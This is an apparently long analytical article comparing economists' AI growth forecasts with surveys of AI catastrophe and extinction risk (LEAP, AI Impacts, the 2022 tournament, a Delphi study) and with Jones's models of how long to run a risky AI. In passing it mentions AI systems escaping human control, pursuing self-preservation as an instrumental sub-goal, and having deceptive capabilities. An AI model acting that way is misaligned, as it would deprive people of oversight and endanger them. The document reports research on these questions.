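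The bottleneck formula can be used to estimate roughly how much automation the forecast implies. If growth were 3.5% instead of 2% for 25 years, output would end up 44% higher. Making 17% of work free would be enough to produce that gain with an elasticity of 0.5, and 31% would be enough even if tasks were not substitutable at all. Making half of all work free by 2050 would at least double output, raising growth to nearly 5% a year.

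So the median forecast fits a world in which AI can do most work but people still do most of it decades later. Slow adoption, legal restrictions and a preference for human service could all produce that outcome. Cost could too, because the scenario only requires AI to be about as cheap as a human professional. At that price, an AI lawyer would save the client nothing, although firms could create more AI lawyers whenever they needed them. The calculation also assumes steady growth, so it leaves out any temporary boom in the 2030s.

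The forecast of 3.5% growth two decades after the change does not fit models in which machines replace people throughout the economy, because those models imply far faster growth. Economists can still consistently make this forecast if they think that "most tasks" leaves out some essential ones. Jones (2026) takes this view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, pointing out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that limit output.

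Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, stresses that Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly. He also calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. An economist who agreed with him could forecast 3.5% growth for the late 2040s and still expect explosive growth afterwards, which the survey did not cover.

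## Forecasts of AI's importance and catastrophic risk from a panel that includes economists

The surveys of economists' growth forecasts did not include a question about the probability of a catastrophe. The nearest substitute is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which economists answer the same questions as computer scientists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Its published catastrophe figures combine the answers of all four groups, and only about a fifth of these experts are economists.

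### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed LEAP's members about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters, who have records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

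According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute looked for economists among highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of the Clark Center's US panel and people who attend conferences on the economics of AI. Fewer than one in ten of those it identified joined the panel. The researchers weight the answers so that the experts who joined resemble the wider group in characteristics such as profession, but this cannot correct for differences they cannot observe. For example, an economist who thinks AI matters a great deal is probably more willing to answer questions about it every month.

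The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with an average of eight hours for the study by Karger and colleagues. The institute pays members partly according to their accuracy, which encourages them to report their true beliefs about next year but can do little to encourage this for forecasts about 2100.

A median for the whole panel is compatible with almost any view among its economists, because they were only 54 of the 231 experts who answered in February 2026. If all 54 had given lower answers than everyone else, the panel's unweighted median would have been the 62nd lowest answer among the other 177 experts, which is still well within the ordinary range of that group's answers.

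### An error in an early result

The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

The two questions can have very different answers. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% even though she thinks the rapid scenario has no chance. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that nobody could dispute it was rapid would give the same answer.

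A blogger called titotal helped identify the problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement of the panel, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected result, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the report with the original wording still circulate.

### How important AI will be, and when

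In April and May 2026 the institute asked how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average put the chance of AI being at Level 8 by 2040 at 35%, Level 9 at 24% and Level 10 at 11%. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. Murphy and colleagues list the industrial revolution as an example of Level 9, so the top two levels roughly correspond to transformative AI. The experts' average forecasts for those two levels add up to 35%, although the scale measures importance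 to society, not output.

This conflicts less with modest growth forecasts than it appears to. A forecaster who sees a 35% chance of transformative AI can still give a modest median growth forecast, because the median falls in the other 65%. Many experts also seem to think that a technology could be as important as agriculture without causing explosive growth. In February, the median expert on the panel gave a 10% chance that US growth would exceed 6% a year in the late 2040s.

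Expectations have risen since the institute first asked the question in the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered Level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These average increases are small, and while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, 11% lowered theirs by as much.

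In the same survey, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of a date after 2065.

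The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held all these median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a better than even chance only by the late 2050s.

She would also give it a 20% chance by 2039, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's answers about the rapid scenario. In February the median expert gave that scenario a 20% chance by 2030, even though it also requires very capable robots. One likely reason is that forecasters pick the closest of three descriptions, so a world that falls well short of the rapid description could still count as rapid. The AGI test is stricter, because AI fails it by falling short in a single occupation. The 20% for the rapid scenario therefore probably overstates the chance that AI will do everything in that description by 2030.

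### Catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophe, using the usual threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. That would be more than 800 million deaths at today's population, though most of humanity could still survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI if progress to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), cites figures from the same survey without specifying a scenario.

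| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | not given |

The institute describes the risk as about five times as high with rapid progress. That is right for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. About half of the risk in the rapid scenario comes after 2050, but it is spread over a longer period, so the implied annual risk falls from roughly 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 to roughly 0.1% for the rest of the century.

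The scenarios stop at 2030, so some of the 2% for slow progress could come from experts who expect machines to surpass people later in the century. The 2% therefore doesn't measure the risk from AI that never becomes very capable.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and societies have less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would become large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective laws. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

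The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The researchers then divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

These shares suggest that the typical expert does not expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much less likely. With rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the 15% total leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which again leaves about 5%. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians from different questions, and it depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe, which experts disagreed about. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in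 every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main alternatives as substantial risks of their own.

### Smaller disasters and large benefits

Experts thought a smaller AI disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by then for the median expert.

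A serious train crash can kill fifty people, so the 62% figure is almost no help in estimating the risk of losing a tenth of humanity. Forecasters most often mentioned AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

The survey also covered some risks closer to economists' usual subjects. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the higher figure would be a small fraction of 1% of US GDP. If progress is rapid, experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That could have large economic effects, but none of the growth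 models described earlier includes it.

The panel does not regard rapid progress as mainly bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the next survey, in which the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 with rapid progress, more than double the recent rate, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

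Experts who give these forecasts can consistently see a 10% risk of catastrophe as well, since a one-in-ten disaster barely moves a median.

### Whether economists differ from the other experts

Murphy and colleagues found that economists, computer scientists, industry professionals and policy researchers differed little in their forecasts in the first three surveys. These covered AI's general progress, its use in science, and its adoption and effects on society. Typical questions were about the share of working hours that AI would assist, AI's electricity use, the spread of driverless taxis and scores on a hard mathematics benchmark. The institute asked about catastrophe only in a later survey.

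The institute compared every pair of professions on each forecast that clearly pointed to faster or slower progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. The professions therefore gave similar answers, though groups of about 60 people are too small for these tests to detect moderate differences reliably.

Answers were less uniform in February 2026, when LEAP repeated some of the questions from the study by Karger and colleagues. An appendix to that study gives the February answers by profession.

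| Median forecast in LEAP, February 2026 | Economists | Computer scientists | AI industry and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| US growth in 2030, no scenario | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| US growth in 2030, rapid scenario | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| US growth in 2050, no scenario | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| US growth in 2050, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
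| Labour force participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55% | 50% | 52% |

The three groups expected the same growth in 2050 when they weren't asked to assume a particular scenario. When all three assumed rapid AI progress, economists expected noticeably less growth than the others. Computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than economists did, but expected it to change the economy more. The groups' forecasts overlap a good deal. For 2030 under rapid progress, the middle half of economists' forecasts ran from 2.8% to 4.8%, and the middle half of computer scientists' ran from 3.5% to 9.3%. Still, the early finding that professions hardly differ does not hold for forecasts of the effects of very capable AI.

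That matters for the catastrophe forecasts, because the 2% and 10% also assume a given scenario. The institute's summary gives no separate figures for economists. They might put the risk with rapid progress at 3% while computer scientists put it at 15%, or the reverse, and the panel's median could be 10% in both cases. The institute's full reports on earlier surveys included tables by profession, so it could probably calculate separate figures for economists from answers it already has.

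### Two surveys of economists compared

The appendix also shows how LEAP's economists compare with those in the main study by Karger and colleagues.

| Economists' median forecast | Main study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| US growth in 2050, no scenario | 2.5% | 3.0% |
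| US growth in 2050, slow progress | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| US growth in 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55% | 55% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, rapid progress | 80% | 80% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the main study's economists did, and expected half a percentage point more growth in 2050 in every case shown. In both surveys, expected growth differed by 1.5 points between slow and rapid progress. This is good evidence that the modest effect in the main study was not caused by its eight-hour format. It is weaker evidence about economists in general, because the institute recruited both groups in similar ways.

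Karger and colleagues suggest that the probabilities could differ because of who took part or when they answered. The main study ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, and LEAP's survey ran from 9 February to 2 March. Some of the main study's respondents answered months earlier, when AI systems were less capable.

The combined figures for all experts are harder to compare because economists made up 57% of the experts in the main study but only 23% in LEAP. With rapid progress, the median expert forecast growth of 4% in 2050 in the main study and 5% in LEAP, and part of that gap reflects the different mix of professions.

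### An illustration with economists' scenario probabilities

As an illustration, economists' probabilities for the three scenarios can be combined with the panel's estimates of catastrophic risk, though neither group of researchers has done this. The average economist in the main study gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. LEAP's median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The institute's summary has no figure for moderate progress, so this calculation assumes that it lies between the two.

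If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress:

0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 10% = 3.1%

If it is as dangerous as rapid progress:

0.39 × 2% + 0.61 × 10% = 6.9%

The answer is therefore about 3% to 7%. LEAP's own economists, who thought rapid progress more likely, would give about 4% to 8%.

The 2050 forecasts are a partial check on the 3% to 7% range for 2100. Weighting the panel's 2050 risks by its own scenario probabilities gives 1.9% to 4.0%, and its median answer when no scenario was specified was 2%. An answer almost at the bottom of the weighted range suggests that experts see moderate progress as nearly as safe as slow progress. If they think the same about 2100, the lower end of the 3% to 7% range is more realistic.

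The 2% and 10% come from a panel in which more than three-quarters of the experts are not economists, so none of these figures is an estimate of what economists believe. The published results don't rule out that economists think AI is a tenth as dangerous in every scenario, in which case the same calculation would give 0.3% to 0.7%.

The calculation also treats medians as if they could be combined like averages. If three experts put the risk with rapid progress at 1%, 10% and 60%, their median is 10% but their average is 24%. Weighting the medians gives neither the group's median overall risk nor its average. The calculation also assumes that economists who expect rapid progress are no more or less worried about it than their colleagues. They could easily be more worried, if they expect rapid progress because they think AI is powerful and fear it for the same reason, or less worried, if they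 expect AI to help solve the problems it creates.

Knowing more about economists' views on AI progress would narrow the risk estimate only slightly. If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 20% adds about half a percentage point to the risk. Using economists' own risk figure for the rapid scenario instead of the panel's 10% could change the estimate much more, but economists have not published one.

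## How AI researchers' catastrophe estimates compare

No published survey appears to have asked economists as a group how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, so economic models that need such an estimate have to take it from elsewhere. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a common nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity, uses figures of about 10–25% that heads of AI companies have mentioned in interviews. It also uses estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it at about 10%.

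AI researchers have estimated the risk of catastrophe in repeated surveys since the early 2010s. Their estimates vary widely with the wording of the question, the size of the disaster and the choice of researchers. Economists have no figure of their own, and this variation would make a comparison difficult even if they did.

### The AI Impacts survey

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey that the research organisation AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses.

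Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome (e.g. human extinction) was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the second question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

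| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

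In the table, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, as also happened in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but random groups of this size should give similar answers to similar questions. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong makes disaster easier to imagine. The wording alone seems to double the median.

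The time limit did not change the median. Respondents may think that any catastrophe would happen within a century, or they may have reported a general level of worry and paid little attention to the dates.

### The criticism and the reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought the results were biased towards alarm. It pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that is pessimistic about AI. If people worried about extinction were much more willing to take part, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

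Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Grace also writes that it was easy to find funders and that much of the money went on paying respondents, typically $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

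Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, and so were the least likely to have taken part out of fear. Their median was also 5%. Selection could still have affected the means, which depend on the most worried respondents, but it probably didn't produce the 5% median.

The objection about wording is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which changing the question's format made college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower. The changed version gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". A drop of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that a researcher who meant a tiny probability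 would have rounded it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The point about rounding is fair, but it doesn't explain why the graduates' answers moved so far, and nobody has tried the same format on AI researchers or economists.

Grace says it is unclear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. "Severe disempowerment" could describe a world in which billions of people are alive but machines make all the important decisions. That outcome would count in this survey but not in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's mixed panel, because AI would not have killed a tenth of humanity.

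*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for probabilities at all treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace largely accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but she thinks they are still worth having because people had often claimed that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, and the survey refutes this.

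AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. The newest published figures are therefore three years old and come from a period of very rapid progress. The estimates had been stable until then, with medians of at least 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

### The 2022 tournament

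The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over several months in 2022. Ezra Karger led the tournament and later led the main study of economists. Superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers made forecasts, first alone and then in teams. They earned rewards for their forecasts and for persuading others.

The tournament kept catastrophe and extinction apart. It defined a catastrophe as LEAP later did, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

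AI experts gave a median estimate of 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and 3% for extinction. Their estimate for catastrophe was therefore four times their estimate for extinction, a bigger difference than AI Impacts got from changing its wording. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. They were far less worried than the AI experts, but they still considered a catastrophe from AI more likely than one from engineered pathogens, which they put at 0.8%.

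Months of argument barely changed either side's estimates. Each group had time to read the other's reasons and was paid to engage with them, so missing information probably doesn't explain the gap. The two sides seem to have started from different assumptions about how often predictions of doom come true and how much weight to give an argument about a technology that does not exist yet.

Superforecasters and AI experts answered identical questions at the same time, after reading the same arguments, and their medians still differed by a factor of almost six. A person's profession or training can evidently affect their estimate a lot. The result doesn't show whether economists would be closer to the AI experts or to the superforecasters, who tend to start from historical frequencies, an approach similar to the way many economists explained their growth forecasts.

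### Familiarity with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. The respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group was less worried and also knew less about safety research. For example, 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals were. (Field's abstract has only 21% having heard of it at all, which cannot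 be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

Economists presumably know less about AI safety than AI researchers do, but there are three problems with inferring that this makes them less worried.

People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the causation could run the other way. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and such a small, committed group can create much of the pattern on its own. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, people who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median as everyone else, although those who had thought about it a lot gave somewhat higher answers. Superforecasters in the tournament also remained unconvinced after months of considering the arguments.

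Field's agreement ratings can't be turned into probabilities either. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is 2% and often hears others put it at 50%. But a headline could make AI experts look alarmed or relaxed, depending on which figure it used.

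### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had them answer in their own words instead of giving probabilities or agreement ratings. Of 3,718 written answers, 3.4% were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The team concludes that people who work on AI mostly regard it as a normal technology.

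The 3.4% is a share of people, not a probability, and it is unrelated to the 3% chance of extinction that the tournament's AI experts gave. If every AI researcher believed that extinction was 5% likely and misinformation was certain, most might well name misinformation.

The AI Impacts survey found much the same pattern when it asked about ordinary concerns. Grace and colleagues report that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Most researchers worry day to day about how people use AI, and the typical researcher also sees a small chance of catastrophe.

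The choice of categories also makes concern about existential risk look rarer than it may be. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though some of those answers were about AI escaping human control. Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit, since one answer could fall into several categories and many answers were not about extinction. Even at 12%, existential danger would be a minority concern, about as common as malicious use.

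Participation was lower than in the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%. They did not offer payment. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are weak evidence of what staff at the leading AI companies think.

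### A much looser catastrophe

The highest recent figures come from a study that used "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

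The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each answering only on those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. If governments and companies took no new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical and affordable precautions, that estimate fell to 12%.

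Harm reached the top level if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. LEAP's death threshold is hundreds of times higher, and a severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The press often left out the financial and intangible criteria. For example, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

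Under this definition, some economists' ordinary forecasts would nearly count as predictions of catastrophe. "Inequality and unemployment" was one of the 24 risks. In the main study of economists, the median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was about four percentage points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, a difference of more than 11 million people. If each of them would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year, the lost wages would exceed $550 billion annually. An economist could expect that outcome and still see almost no risk of mass death.

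Saeri and colleagues discuss most of these difficulties. They note that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do. They also warn against concluding that at least one of the 18 catastrophes is very likely, because they didn't ask for that probability and the risks overlap.

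LEAP provides a rough test of how much of the gap comes from the definition. Even with rapid AI progress, its experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, about a twentieth of the highest Delphi figure. But they gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a smaller AI disaster, which needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 at 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of one by 2031. With a similar financial threshold and deadline, the two panels' estimates are much closer.

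### Which figures can be compared

The table puts the main probabilities side by side. All are medians except the Delphi figure, which is a mean.

| Who was asked | Outcome | By when | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No limit | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | None | 5% |
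| AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Long run | Machines can do every task | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | 12% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
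| LEAP's mixed experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% |
| LEAP's mixed experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% |
| AI risk specialists, 2025 Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No new precautions | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| Economists as a group | Any of these | – | – | No published figure |

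The most reliable comparison is between AI experts and superforecasters within the tournament, because only the people differ. Comparing slow and rapid progress within LEAP is also reliable, because the same people answered for both.

The tournament and LEAP are harder to compare. They use the same definition and deadline, but LEAP's forecasts assume rapid AI progress, and its panel includes economists and policy researchers. The difference between the tournament's 12% and LEAP's 10% therefore doesn't show that experts have become slightly less worried, or that adding economists lowered the figure. The tournament's AI experts might have given a figure much higher than 12% if they had assumed rapid progress too.

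The AI Impacts median of 5% for the next 100 years is reasonably consistent with the tournament's median of 3% for extinction, and the higher figure covers a longer period and a broader outcome. Two quite different methods produced similar medians for AI researchers, which makes it less likely that either is simply a result of the format used.

The Delphi figure should not be compared with the others, because its threshold is much lower and it is a mean. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was about three times the median for the same question.

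Catastrophe estimates depend as much on who counts as an AI researcher as on the question asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives results from a survey of the early 2010s that asked four groups of experts for the probability of an existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI. The two more theoretical groups gave 18% and 24%, and the two more technical ones gave 6% and 8%. Estimates can also come from audiences further still from the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range among people who answered a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question before a public event on AI risk at Harvard. They had chosen to attend, so the gap between their median and the AI Impacts median of 5% shows how much self-selection can affect estimates, though the new wording and two more years of AI progress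 may also have contributed.

### Whether economists see less risk

Economists are plausibly less worried than AI researchers, but there is no direct evidence for this. The best indirect evidence comes from the growth forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues. An economist who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction before the late 2040s should have entered −100% as their 10th-percentile forecast, but only about a quarter of economists entered anything below zero, even when assuming rapid AI progress. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to something like extinction.

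This difference may be real, but most of the AI researchers were asked about the risk without a deadline. Someone who puts extinction at 3% by 2050 and 12% eventually would count as worried in the AI researchers' survey but would not show up in the economists' survey. Some economists probably also left disasters out of their answers, as Chandar did when he answered questions about jobs. On the other hand, some of the economists who entered negative numbers feared unrest or falling demand, so the share worried about extinction was presumably well below a quarter. Overall, the evidence slightly favours the view that economists see less risk, but it doesn't show how much less.

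Economists' modest growth forecasts are very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because the slow-moving firms and regulators they expect to hold back output might do nothing to stop a system that had escaped human control.

Estimates of catastrophic risk vary with the wording of the question and the outcome it covers. A change of wording moved AI researchers' median from 5% to 10%, and a change from catastrophe to extinction moved the tournament's AI experts from 12% to 3%. So even if a survey gave economists a median of 3%, comparing it with the 5% from AI Impacts would not establish that economists see less risk than AI researchers do. A convincing comparison would need both professions to answer the same question at the same time. LEAP's economists and computer scientists did so in early summer 2026, but the institute's summary gives only the combined median.

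## How economists model extinction risk

An economist can study extinction risk by assuming a probability and working out what a society should do if that probability is right. The models below take this approach, so they aren't evidence of how many economists believe in a given risk. Charles Jones of Stanford, who wrote two of the main papers, describes the yearly risks in the first as "completely made up".

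### How long to run a dangerous technology

The simplest model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). A society has an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. The society chooses how many years to run the AI. If people survive, they keep their higher living standard permanently.

Jones compares the gain from running the AI for one more year with the expected loss. The value that Americans place on their lives implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore an expected loss equal to 6% of a year's consumption. The extra growth adds 10% to consumption, so the society should run the AI.

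As people get richer, however, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The society should stop when the two sides are equal:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk, society stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3.

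| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A society with a γ of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. A society with a γ of 2 switches the AI off after less than five years. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so none of these societies should switch the AI on.

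People in the same society could disagree too. The model implies that the poor would take larger gambles than the rich, because they have more to gain from extra consumption. In slides from 2025, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. He also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and one that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

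| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

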